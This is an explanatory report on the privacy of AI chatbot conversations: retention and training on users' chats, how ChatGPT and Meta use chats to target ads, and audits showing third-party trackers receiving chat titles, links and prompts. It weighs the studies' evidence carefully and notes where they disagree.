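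Anthropic may keep a chat for two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy. It may keep the classification scores, which are numbers and don't contain the conversation, for seven years. Writing about abuse or self-harm doesn't necessarily break the policy, but a classifier can flag it by mistake, and such mistakes seem more likely with these subjects than with everyday ones.

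Removing the account name also gives limited protection. In 2025, contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Goel and Webb of *Business Insider* that they routinely saw information that identified users. According to King and colleagues, the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Evidence about what reviewers see is rare, and this example concerns only one company. Google and Anthropic may handle the process better, but their policies alone can't establish that.

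### Sensitive details and children's chats

California's law, like the GDPR, gives sensitive data extra protection. In the 2025 documents, King and colleagues found that only Microsoft said it removed specific kinds of personal data from chats before training. These included names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data, and Microsoft also said it blurred faces in images. OpenAI and Anthropic now describe similar efforts in general terms. OpenAI says it takes steps "to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data, and Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Neither gives a figure for how much personal data remains after these steps.

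Filters can find phone numbers much more easily than sensitive disclosures. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV. The diagnosis is itself sensitive, and a conversation might also reveal that the person caught the virus by injecting drugs. Software that deleted only the name would leave those details in, but if it deleted everything sensitive, there might be little of the conversation left to train on.

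King and colleagues also report that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. Google stated that it would train on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred the practice because the companies accepted teenagers and described no separate treatment for their data. The finding for Amazon is again doubtful, because the paper's table lists the company as not allowing teenagers' accounts.

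OpenAI's later documents support the inference about OpenAI. The company says a parent with a linked teen account can control whether the teenager's conversations help improve its models, which implies that it can otherwise use them. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18, though in 2025 it didn't check ages at sign-up. Its July 2026 policy allows it to ask for confirmation of age.

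King and colleagues object that children can't legally consent to companies keeping their chats and training on them. Parental controls address this problem only in families that use them. A teenager who wants to ask a chatbot about sex or self-harm has a reason to avoid an account that a parent can manage.

### Companion apps

Researchers criticised companion apps' policies before the comparisons of assistants appeared. Piispanen and colleagues (2024), as cited by Zhan and colleagues, compared Replika's privacy policy with press reports about the app. They argued that a policy could comply with European law and still obscure broad data collection and profiling.

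Zhan and colleagues extended this work to six romantic chatbots. Three were Western (Replika, Nomi and Ani, a character in xAI's Grok) and three were Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Two researchers coded all the privacy policies and terms of service, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion.

All six companies' policies let them use people's conversations to train or improve their systems, and only three offer a way to refuse. Grok has a switch, Zhumengdao requires users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offers both. The researchers found no opt-out at Replika, Nomi or Xingye. The companion apps compare badly with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on this point, although people presumably tell a romantic chatbot more than they tell an assistant.

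None of the six treats intimacy as a separate kind of sensitive data, so a declaration of love falls under the same general rules as account and technical data. Nomi's terms warn that transmissions "may be unencrypted", which would let someone who intercepted them read the messages. But Nomi was also the only one to promise immediate deletion.

The terms of service also contain broad licences, which are permissions to use what people write. Replika's is "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable", so it never expires, the user can't withdraw it, and the company can pass the permission on to others. Nomi's covers uses connected with financing or selling the service. Christakis reports that in January 2026 the social network X, through which many people use Grok, extended its licence to cover prompts and answers "for any purpose", including training.

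Zhan and colleagues argue that such licences nullify the opt-outs. That may be too strong, because a company can hold a broad licence and still promise to use it more narrowly, and a privacy setting could be such a promise. But a user who reads both documents can't easily tell which would prevail in a dispute.

Their better argument is that companies continue to rely on the consent people gave when they registered, before they had any attachment to the chatbot. People may later fall in love with it, or at least come to rely on it, and tell it things they never expected to tell anyone. Chiu and Foote's interviewees described something like this when they said they had shared more than they intended.

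The study did not systematically compare romantic apps with ordinary assistants, a gap its researchers acknowledge. Some of the clauses they criticise are common across the industry. The timing problem also affects anyone who starts using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and ends up discussing their marriage. It is probably worse in companion apps because they sell attachment.

The apps differed more in how they protected minors than in their rules on training. The Chinese apps used real-name checks to find underage users, and Maoxiang kept verified minors in a restricted mode until they turned 18. Replika and Nomi stated that they were for adults but described no way to check users' ages. Grok accepted users aged 13 and over.

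### The providers' case and the problem of consent

One of the two main reasons providers give for training on chats is that it improves answers. OpenAI argues that real conversations make its models more accurate and better at solving users' specific problems. In the documents that King and colleagues examined, Microsoft argued more specifically that varied conversations help Copilot with regional languages and cultural references. That claim is credible, because text written for the web may differ from how someone in a small town describes chest pain.

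Companies do not necessarily need everyone's conversations by default. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic built its earlier models without general access to consumers' chats. The companies could reply that business customers benefit from what the models learn from everyone else, and that everyone would be worse off if nobody contributed. That may be true, but consumers then supply the data while businesses get both the improvement and the privacy, which King and colleagues call a two-tiered system.

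Anthropic's other reason was safety, and it told users that their chats would make its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Reducing false flags does require ordinary chats, since a classifier has to learn what harmless text looks like. But for detecting harm, Anthropic already allows itself to use flagged conversations from people who have refused training. Safety is therefore a better reason for using those flagged conversations than for training on users' chats by default.

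King and colleagues mainly object that a default isn't consent, because most people leave default settings unchanged, especially when they can't see the consequences. The name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", also makes refusing sound selfish, which the researchers describe as an attempt to make people feel guilty.

Survey results are consistent with the objection but don't prove it. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, which Christakis cites, fewer than 29% accepted the use of health-related information for training. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to make the low opt-out rate poor evidence that users agree to training.

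Asking users to opt in to training would give providers less data, and the people who agreed might not be typical. It would be practical, though, since Google already does this for audio from Gemini Live, its spoken chat feature, which it doesn't use to improve its services unless the user turns this on. The transcript of the same conversation falls under the Keep Activity setting, so Google can train on it without asking separately, even though a transcript of someone describing a failing marriage contains nearly all the sensitive details.

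## How chats are used to choose advertisements

An ad system uses what a person writes to a chatbot to choose the ads that person sees, sometimes directly under the answer. Training, by contrast, mixes the conversation with a vast number of others. OpenAI explains how ads work in ChatGPT in help pages for users and in instructions for advertisers, and the instructions often reveal more.

### How ChatGPT picks an ad

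OpenAI shows no ads in temporary chats or to people it believes are under 18. It estimates age partly from the topics people discuss and the times they use ChatGPT. Suppose a man on ChatGPT's free plan writes that he wakes at four every morning with a sore back, and asks which mattress to buy. If neither exception applies, OpenAI's system still has to check whether the conversation is too sensitive to carry an ad.

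If the conversation passes, the system compares its subject and apparent purpose with the available ads, including their titles, text and linked web pages. Advertisers can influence the matching with context hints, which describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. A mattress company might write "people who sleep badly or have back pain". In many places, advertisers can also limit an ad to certain cities or postal codes, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*.

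When several ads fit, OpenAI ranks them by relevance and the advertisers' bids, among other factors, but doesn't say how much each one counts. OpenAI's original announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), mentioned only relevance to the chat. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, and can ask the system to favour people who seem likely to buy something.

Up to this point the ad is contextual. If the man has personalisation on, the system can also use his past chats, his memory entries and his reactions to earlier ads. For example, if he told ChatGPT last month that he was moving into a small flat after a separation, the system could favour an ad for a cheap single mattress. Personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), a comparison of seven chatbots and some related services.

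Users can turn off personalisation altogether. They can instead use a switch labelled "Past chats and memory" to keep older conversations out of ad selection, though the system can still learn from the ads they click or hide.

Memory can also affect ads indirectly. If ChatGPT remembers the separation, it may recommend a single mattress. OpenAI lists such personalised replies among the material it can use to personalise ads, but not among the signals it uses when personalisation is off.

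The ad system keeps its own records, including the ads a person has viewed and the topics it uses to choose more ads. Users can inspect and delete these records, though OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove them from its servers. Clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, but if a user asks ChatGPT about the ad, ChatGPT can refer back to that conversation in later chats, as it can with any other.

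### The rollout and the people who see ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. In March it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, which Zoltan dates to 24 August. On 21 October the number of countries with ads reached 89, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

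Ads appear only on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. The Plus plan, at $20 a month, has no ads, and neither do the more expensive plans or those for businesses and schools. Free users can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

People who can't spare $20 a month are therefore more likely to have their chats used for advertising. Income may also matter among users of the plans that carry ads. For *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from areas with different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household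 income. If that rate held throughout, the odds would have been roughly a third lower for an account from an area where the median household income was $20,000 higher.

The study can't explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated users may have had different kinds of conversations. The researchers found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

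OpenAI says that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland, so users there get only contextual ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, wrote a week after the European launch that OpenAI would ask users to opt in before it personalised their ads. If it does so in Europe, users there will be offered a choice that Americans have to look for in the settings. The exception doesn't cover the United Kingdom, which is not in the EEA.

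### Ads aimed at lists of people

In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system for the technology news site 404 Media by buying two ads. Both ads carried the message that ChatGPT wasn't private and that OpenAI hired people to read chats, and linked to the site's earlier article about those readers. Cox used a context hint to aim the ads at people asking about privacy or current technology. Advertisers can also target people they already know.

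Cox also found that advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which Android phones supply for ad tracking. OpenAI checks the list against its users, and the advertiser can target ads at those who match. This is good evidence of the tools OpenAI offers, but an outsider buying ads can't see how OpenAI does the matching.

Advertisers may upload the addresses as they are or hash them first. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. OpenAI can therefore find its own users in the upload by hashing their addresses and looking for identical strings. This means hashing protects the addresses of people who don't use ChatGPT better than those of people who do. Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes raw addresses when an advertiser uploads them, as Meta does, and got no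 direct answer.

An advertiser can target ads at the people on a list only if OpenAI matches at least 25,000 of them to ChatGPT accounts, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. Cox instead describes 25,000 as the minimum number of entries on the list. If a shop listed 60,000 customers and OpenAI matched 20,000, the shop couldn't target ads at them, but it could still use the list to exclude them from seeing its ads. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* explains that a small target list could single out a few identifiable people, whereas excluding a few people doesn't concentrate ads on anyone.

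OpenAI applies the minimum audience size again after the advertiser has combined a target list with an exclusion list. Otherwise an advertiser could upload a list of 30,000 people and then exclude all but one. The same instructions mention no further check for campaigns also restricted to a single postal code.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI also said that being on a list doesn't by itself cause someone to see an ad, and that advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals.

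The minimum list size does more to prevent advertisers from singling people out than to protect sensitive groups. A list of 40,000 customers for incontinence products is well above the minimum, but those customers might not want OpenAI to know what they bought. OpenAI's separate requirements for the data that advertisers may use might rule out such a list, but the minimum size wouldn't.

Cox acknowledges that uploaded lists are fairly standard in online advertising. ChatGPT differs in letting an advertiser combine a list of known people with a description of the conversation topics it wants to target. The advertiser can also bid up to ten times its usual maximum for people on a list.

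The personalisation setting mentions past chats, activity and preferences but not lists uploaded by advertisers, so users can't tell from the wording whether it affects those lists. OpenAI advises advertisers to avoid such lists in Europe while personalisation is unavailable there. This suggests that OpenAI treats the lists as a form of personalisation, but doesn't prove that switching off the setting stops their use.

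### What advertisers find out

OpenAI promises that advertisers never get a user's chats, memories, name or email address. It does not promise that it won't use the chats for ads itself.

A click can still reveal something about a chat to the advertiser. The mattress company could run one ad aimed at conversations about back pain and another aimed at people furnishing a first home, each with its own link. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics* mentions landing pages with tracking parameters, which are codes in a web address that can show where a visitor came from. If the man clicks the back-pain ad and orders a mattress, the company has his name and can reasonably guess that he has back pain, even though OpenAI hasn't shown it the chat.

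A guess about someone based on an ad they clicked could be wrong, because context hints don't work as exact rules. In July 2026, SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, collected ads from 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that about 14% of the ads were no closer in subject to their own prompt than to one picked at random. A click on a narrowly aimed ad is therefore weak evidence about any one person, but it is more useful to a company that can combine it with data it already has.

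Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. Zoltan quotes OpenAI's US privacy policy, under which the company receives information about purchases people make from its advertisers. One route is tracking code that advertisers put on their own sites. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) reports that an OpenAI cookie seems designed to link activity on those sites to ChatGPT accounts, though the investigators didn't observe the link being made.

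OpenAI separately advertises its own products on other companies' sites. To do this, it shares identifiers such as cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses with social networks and ad platforms, along with facts such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It says it doesn't share conversations or uploaded files. Users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy", which is separate from the setting for ads inside ChatGPT.

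OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that they run on separate systems. The study of simulated accounts found that the ads looked clearly separate from the answer text, but only someone with access to OpenAI's systems could confirm that advertisers have no effect on what ChatGPT recommends.

### How Meta uses chats with its assistant

Meta shows no ads in chats with its assistant, Meta AI, but since 16 December 2025 it has used those chats to help choose the ads, ordinary posts and other content people see on Facebook and Instagram. It uses both typed and spoken conversations, and Meta says it can also use some interactions through its smart glasses, according to Axios.

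Meta's rules bar it from using conversations about certain subjects to choose ads. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) lists health, political views and sexual orientation among these subjects, and Axios adds religion. Meta doesn't use any chats to choose ads in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

Everywhere else, people who use Meta AI can't opt out. Zoltan found no setting for it and could only suggest keeping WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking a person's accounts. Meta has begun introducing an "Incognito Chat" mode, in which its servers process a question only to answer it and store nothing. That would presumably keep a conversation from being used for advertising, but it isn't an opt-out, because the user has to choose the mode before bringing up anything private.

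Meta's design makes it harder to notice when a chat has been used to choose an ad. When an ad appears under a ChatGPT answer, the conversation is an obvious possible cause, and the user can open a menu to see why the ad appeared. If someone asks Meta AI about cots on Monday and sees an ad for a pram on Instagram on Thursday, the ad could be based on the chat, a search or a friend's baby photos.

### Where the other providers stand

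Microsoft shows ads in Copilot to signed-in users without a Microsoft 365 subscription. According to Zoltan, who checked the companies' help and news pages on 6 December 2026, Microsoft uses the current chat to choose these ads. If personalisation is on, it can also use chat history, memories and other data it holds. Users can turn personalisation off.

Google places ads in AI Mode and in the AI summaries that appear above search results. The separate Gemini app has no ads, and by default Google doesn't use Gemini chats for advertising. Zoltan advises users not to connect their Gemini chats to AI Mode. Gemini may soon carry ads too, since on 1 December the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Google had advertised a job for someone to bring ads to it.

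In August 2025 advertisers heard that they would be able to pay for placement in Grok, but Zoltan found no sign that this had started. Perplexity, an AI search service, tried ads and phased them out in late 2025.

Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. According to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, it argued that a conversation with an assistant should be a "place to think" and that ads don't belong in long reasoning or talk about sensitive subjects. It also ran Super Bowl commercials about the decision, which would make a reversal embarrassing. But not training on consumers' chats by default was also a selling point until Anthropic changed its terms in 2025.

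### Which conversations count as sensitive

To keep ads out of sensitive conversations, a provider's software first has to identify them, for example by inferring that somebody is grieving or about to lose their home. Even this protection therefore requires analyzing the most private chats. Providers already run similar checks to find users in danger, and using one to block an ad seems harmless, but it is difficult to decide which uses are acceptable.

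OpenAI's help page for users gives only a few examples of sensitive topics. *Ad policies* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 20 November, lists many more. Some entries mainly protect advertisers, who don't want to appear beside gore or piracy. Others protect users who have sensitive health conditions or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, or who face grief, loneliness, relationship distress, unstable housing or serious financial hardship. The woman who wrote about her husband, her drinking and the rent should therefore see no ads in that conversation if the software classifies it correctly.

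It is less clear whether the policy excludes ads from chats about milder worries. It refers to "serious" hardship and "significant" distress, and says that a passing reference doesn't necessarily rule out an ad. A man who mentions waking at four with a sore back could probably still be shown an ad for a mattress. Someone who asks how to pay off two credit cards may also fall outside the exclusion, and OpenAI lets approved lenders advertise personal loans in the United States.

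A chat describing a marriage falling apart is about relationship distress, but one asking which divorce form to file looks like a request for legal information. Since August, OpenAI has accepted ads from licensed lawyers in the United States, and an ad for a good lawyer might be useful to someone filing for divorce. But people in great distress sometimes ask short, practical questions, and the software has little besides their wording from which to detect that distress.

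OpenAI has also narrowed the exclusion since ads began. Its February announcement said ads couldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it ended its blanket ban on ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, keeping the ban only for sensitive ones. Search Engine Journal noted in August that OpenAI had added updates to the February announcement but left the original sentence in place. Someone who read only that page would expect broader protection than the current policy provides.

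Rules about who may advertise also give users some protection. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered an imaginary free chatbot that chose ads based on intimate disclosures. They worried that it would show casino promotions to people who admitted a gambling problem, and predatory financial products to people in debt. OpenAI currently bans ads for gambling, debt settlement and credit repair, and it keeps all ads out of conversations about gambling. These rules address the workshop's clearest examples, although a personal loan from an approved lender can still be a bad idea for someone who already owes too much.

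The participants also argued that a chatbot which offers support and carries ads has a conflict of interest, and that users can't tell whether a recommendation serves them or an advertiser. This objection is harder to address with a list of banned products. OpenAI labels ads and separates them from answers to prevent users from confusing the two, but labels don't settle whether advertising also gives a company an incentive to draw out more disclosures.

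The exclusion has a larger gap. OpenAI's rule determines where an ad can appear, but neither the ad policy nor the help page rules out using a sensitive chat to choose an ad shown elsewhere. Suppose the woman opens a new conversation the next day and asks only what a one-bedroom flat costs. That conversation can carry an ad because nothing in it is sensitive. If personalisation is on, the system may also draw on her past chats and memory, which include what she wrote about the marriage. OpenAI says it uses only "select signals" from these, and it may well leave out the sensitive ones, but it doesn't say so.

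Meta's rule instead limits which conversations can influence ads, regardless of where the ads appear. In principle this deals better with the woman's second conversation, because a chat about her health shouldn't affect later ads at all. But it works only if the software can separate sensitive subjects from ordinary ones. A question about cots is about shopping, but it can reveal a pregnancy just as a health question about morning sickness can. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, a study of women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, also notes that it is unclear how Meta will enforce its topic exclusions.

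The available measurements don't test how well either exclusion works. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of ChatGPT prompts in its healthcare category, slightly above the 25.94% for all its prompts. But SE Ranking had chosen commercial prompts and didn't publish the list, so the category may contain no prompts from anyone describing an illness, only questions about things like buying dental insurance. OpenAI's rules allow ads beside many questions of that sort.

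SE Ranking's figures for relationships need the same caution. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ads appeared on prompts in that category, and that more than half of those ads were unrelated to the subject. OpenAI's system may avoid using the subject of such conversations, or few advertisers may have had anything suitable to sell. The site ChatGPT Ad Library has collected over 43,000 ads, but it also uses consumer prompts.

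A proper test would need pairs of conversations in which users ask for the same product but only one mentions a private difficulty. One user might ask for a cheap flat because of a new job, and another because her husband has become violent. If the safeguard works, ads should appear under the first request but not the second. The researchers would also have to vary how openly the second user describes the danger, because the policy treats a passing mention differently from a main topic. No outside group seems to have published such a test.

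Even that would detect only ads in the wrong place. To find out whether a sensitive chat affects ads in later conversations, researchers would need to compare the ads shown over the following weeks to two sets of accounts that are identical except that only one set has the sensitive chat in its history.

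## What outside trackers receive from chat pages

Chat pages in a browser often contain code from companies other than the chatbot's provider. Code of this kind that reports what the user does on the page is called a third-party tracker. Providers install trackers to count visitors, find bugs, offer a help window or check whether their ads brought in customers. Unlike the ads inside ChatGPT, a tracker can send part of the chat itself to another company.

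### How part of a chat leaves the page

Trackers usually report the title and address of the page a person is on. On a shop's website, the title might be the name of a shoe. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page, often titled with a generated summary of the chat.

*Penny for Your Prompts*, an audit by researchers at Stony Brook University, traced how trackers get the titles of chat pages, using a browser that logs everything a script reads from a page. Google Analytics, a tool for studying visits to a website, got the title from the browser. Meta Pixel, which reports visits to Meta for use in advertising, read it from the page's code. Both do the same on any website, so the leaks look more like carelessness than a plan to sell conversations. The company that runs the tracker receives the same words in either case.

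The address of a chat page usually contains a code that identifies the conversation. The code doesn't reveal the subject, but if the provider lets anyone with the address open the chat, a tracker that receives the address can retrieve the whole conversation.

Typed text can leave the page in several ways. You.com put the user's prompt in the page address, so every tracker that collected addresses also got the prompt. *Tracking Conversations* reports that Genspark sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map, and suggests that Genspark could have looked up the place on its own servers and sent only the coordinates.

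Session replay tools collect the most. Website owners use them to see where visitors get stuck. Microsoft Clarity, the one that appears most often in these studies, copies the text and layout of a page so that the owner can replay the visit. On a chat page, that text is the conversation, and it can include the chatbot's answers and, if the page displays them, the user's name and email address.

Trackers link this data to a person through identifiers. A cookie, a small piece of data stored in the browser, lets a tracker recognise that browser on later visits. An email address identifies the person more directly, and hashing it gives little protection if the recipient already has the address. On Claude and on Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral, the help window sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, which makes the window, as soon as the page loaded, even if the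 user never opened it.

### What one title gives away

A woman who lost a pregnancy at eleven weeks might ask a chatbot how to get through her first day back at work. If the chatbot names the chat "Coping after miscarriage", a tracker could send that title to an advertising company with a hash of her email address.

The title suggests that she was pregnant until recently and is finding the loss hard, and the time of the message gives a rough date for the loss. If she has a social media account with the same company under that address, the company can match the hash and connect the title to her name and everything else in the account. It doesn't learn about the eleven weeks or the job, which appear only in the chat.

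The company could also draw the wrong conclusion. She might have been asking for her sister or writing a novel, and the company couldn't tell from the title alone.

This kind of leak is not new, since a health website with an article called "Coping after miscarriage" would also send that title to its trackers. But chat titles can be more personal because a chatbot writes each one about a single person's problem. Few publishers, writing for all their readers, would call an article "Husband's affair and rent".

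### How many services leak

Between 6 and 20 May 2026, the Stony Brook researchers tested 42 platforms, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 were built for education, health or law. Working from the eastern United States, they opened accounts, accepted all cookies and entered two prompts on each platform, one harmless and one more sensitive. On the general chatbots, they asked about the weather and then asked for a dentist. On the health chatbots, the sensitive prompt described anxiety and an interest in medication. They then moved between the two chats and searched the outgoing traffic for the exact prompts and titles.

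The researchers found that 21 platforms sent titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. Both totals count iAsk twice, because the researchers listed its companion mode separately. The most extreme case was You.com, where each time the researchers submitted a prompt, their browser sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it.

Thirteen of the 21 were general chatbots, and 11 of those 13 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases, the same company received both the address and part of the conversation. In six of these, the researchers could see how the company might link the two, because they arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier. ChatGPT wasn't one of the eight, because Google received the email address and Meta received the title.

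The specialised chatbots leaked about as often. AI Lawyer sent the title and the email address in a single request to both Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But the only health chatbot listed as leaking conversations was iAsk's companion mode.

For *Tracking Conversations*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, entered one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", in 20 popular chatbots and recorded the traffic until the answer was complete. Seventeen of the chatbots shared some information with at least one third party, and 15 shared the chat's link or identifier. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity readable text from both the prompt and the answer.

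The researchers then compared this traffic with the 20 privacy policies. All of them disclosed that the company might collect and use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support, but eight described the recipients only in general terms. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some outside companies but left out Clarity, the one receiving the conversation. Claude and OpenRouter did better, with long lists of recipients and descriptions of the data they get. The Stony Brook team found a more direct conflict at several platforms, which promised not to sell or share user data for targeted advertising while advertising trackers on their pages collected parts of chats.

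The third study comes from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine large services in the browser and eight of them as Android apps. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, they ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 with health-related prompts, and varied the cookie choice, the account type and whether they shared the chat. All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed links, titles, prompts or screenshots.

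Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that links were the most common leak, coming from five of the websites. Grok, Gemini and Le Chat passed on titles. Perplexity's Android app sent Wingify, a testing service, the text people typed. Because the other two studies didn't test apps, much less is known about phones, where many people have their most private chats.

### What refusing cookies changes

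Refusing optional cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services in the IMDEA study active. That figure counts the services a chatbot contacts, not how much chat data still leaked. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that trackers at four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data after a refusal, and that paying for an account made no clear difference.

Refusing cookies on Claude stopped much of the sharing, though Intercom received the links to chats whatever the user chose. LeakyLM, an earlier IMDEA report on four services, describes how Anthropic's servers were set up to forward users' activity, including their email address and the page address, to eleven advertising and marketing services if they had accepted all cookies. Anthropic had explicitly blocked the conversation's title from the data going to Facebook. The researchers had to infer the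 forwarding from configuration files, because traffic between two companies' servers never passes through the user's browser. An ad blocker can't stop it for the same reason.

The evidence on private chats is mixed. The Davis researchers repeated their test in the private modes of seven chatbots and saw no chat content or user identity reach a third party. LeakyLM warns that users' data went to trackers whether or not they used private mode, but its published results don't show private chats separately.

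### Why the counts differ

These studies can't be averaged into a single leak rate, partly because they tested different services. The Stony Brook list includes many small platforms such as Writesonic and EduBrain, whereas IMDEA chose nine of the best-known assistants.

The researchers also disagreed about who counts as a third party. Gemini sends chat titles to Google Analytics, and IMDEA treated this as a third-party disclosure even though Google owns both. The other two teams excluded companies under the same ownership, so *Tracking Conversations* lists Gemini as one of only three chatbots that contacted no third party. IMDEA's definition seems more useful for someone who wants to keep a chat away from Google's advertising business, while the narrower one is better for determining whether another company has received the data.

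The leaks that testers found also depended on what they did on the page. A chatbot often writes a chat's title only after its first answer, when some trackers have already sent their report. The Stony Brook team tested nine leaking platforms one action at a time. Six leaked something as soon as the user submitted a prompt, but all nine leaked the title when the user went back to an earlier chat, so a test that stops after one answer would miss some leaks. On Writesonic, even deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

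The studies also disagree in a way that definitions don't explain. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, the three services that sent conversation text to Clarity in the Davis study, were all in the Stony Brook sample, but none is among its nine prompt leakers. The services may have changed their settings in the weeks between the tests. The Davis researchers also unpacked compressed data before searching it, while the Stony Brook paper describes searching for the text in its original and web-encoded forms, which could have missed a compressed recording. Either way, a service missing from one study's list isn't necessarily safe.

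### Links that open the whole chat

A leaked link matters most when the provider doesn't check who is opening it. LeakyLM found that Grok conversations were open by default to anyone with the link, and that chats by people without an account were always public. Grok sent these links to Google Analytics regardless of the user's cookie choice, and to Meta and TikTok if the user accepted cookies. Perplexity chats by people without an account were also open.

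On the other services, a chat becomes public when the user shares it. All nine services let people open shared chats without logging in, and Cornelißen reports that code from nine outside companies ran on the sharing pages and could read the entire conversation. When a user shared a Grok chat, TikTok's tracker received the address of a screenshot and the text of messages. Search engines can also find shared links, as they did with the chats Mollaeefar and colleagues studied. If a user later makes their Grok chats private, links that were already shared keep working until the user revokes them separately.

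ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objects that the IMDEA report was too dramatic about ChatGPT and Claude, whose links normally work only for the account holder. This is right about the links, and "leaking your conversations" does suggest that strangers could read them. But LeakyLM also recorded ChatGPT sending chat titles to Google Analytics for free users who were logged in.

### What the recipients did with it

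None of the three studies could observe what recipients did with the data. A recipient might have deleted it, used it only to count visits for the provider, or added it to an advertising profile. Where one company received both a title and an email address, it could have connected them, but the traffic doesn't show whether it did. LeakyLM states that its researchers had no evidence of trackers reading conversations.

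The IMDEA team placed test links inside chats to find out whether anyone was reading the conversations. The links in Grok conversations received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries, over a period of hours to days. Something had evidently extracted the links from the chats, but the team couldn't tell from the visits whether it belonged to xAI, a tracker or somebody else. Confirming how the recipients used the data would require their internal records, which outside researchers have no power to demand.

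### Fixes and the request for a European review

Some providers acted quickly. The Stony Brook researchers confirmed that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers collecting conversation data from their web pages. TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's settings after the researchers wrote to it. Four other companies passed the report on to their teams, and two acknowledged it. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after a user sued it in the United States.

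xAI had not answered IMDEA's notice of 17 April by the time of the September paper, and Grok's links were still public on 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Removing trackers from the page may not have been enough in Grok's case, because LeakyLM found that it also passed titles and links to Meta and TikTok through a server. OpenAI added a mention of third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August, though the researchers don't know whether their findings prompted this.

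Providers could prevent most of these leaks without giving up analytics. *Tracking Conversations* recommends keeping the user's words out of page titles, removing chat identifiers from the addresses that trackers receive, and hiding conversation text from replay tools. *Penny for Your Prompts* also suggests vaguer titles, though these would make old chats slightly harder to find.

The IMDEA team reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the United Kingdom on 13 April. On 27 May, Spain's AEPD cited the work and asked for the subject to go before a June plenary of the European Data Protection Board. Cornelißen notes that the paper doesn't give the outcome. In late September, *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* (del Castillo, 2026) reported that European privacy authorities were analysing the findings.

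## Why a company might gain from hearing more, and what holds it back

If a user answers one more personal question from a chatbot, the provider might use the answer to improve its models, give advice that a rival can't match or choose better ads. The user might also stay subscribed for longer. All of these gains are plausible, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### What one more disclosure could be worth

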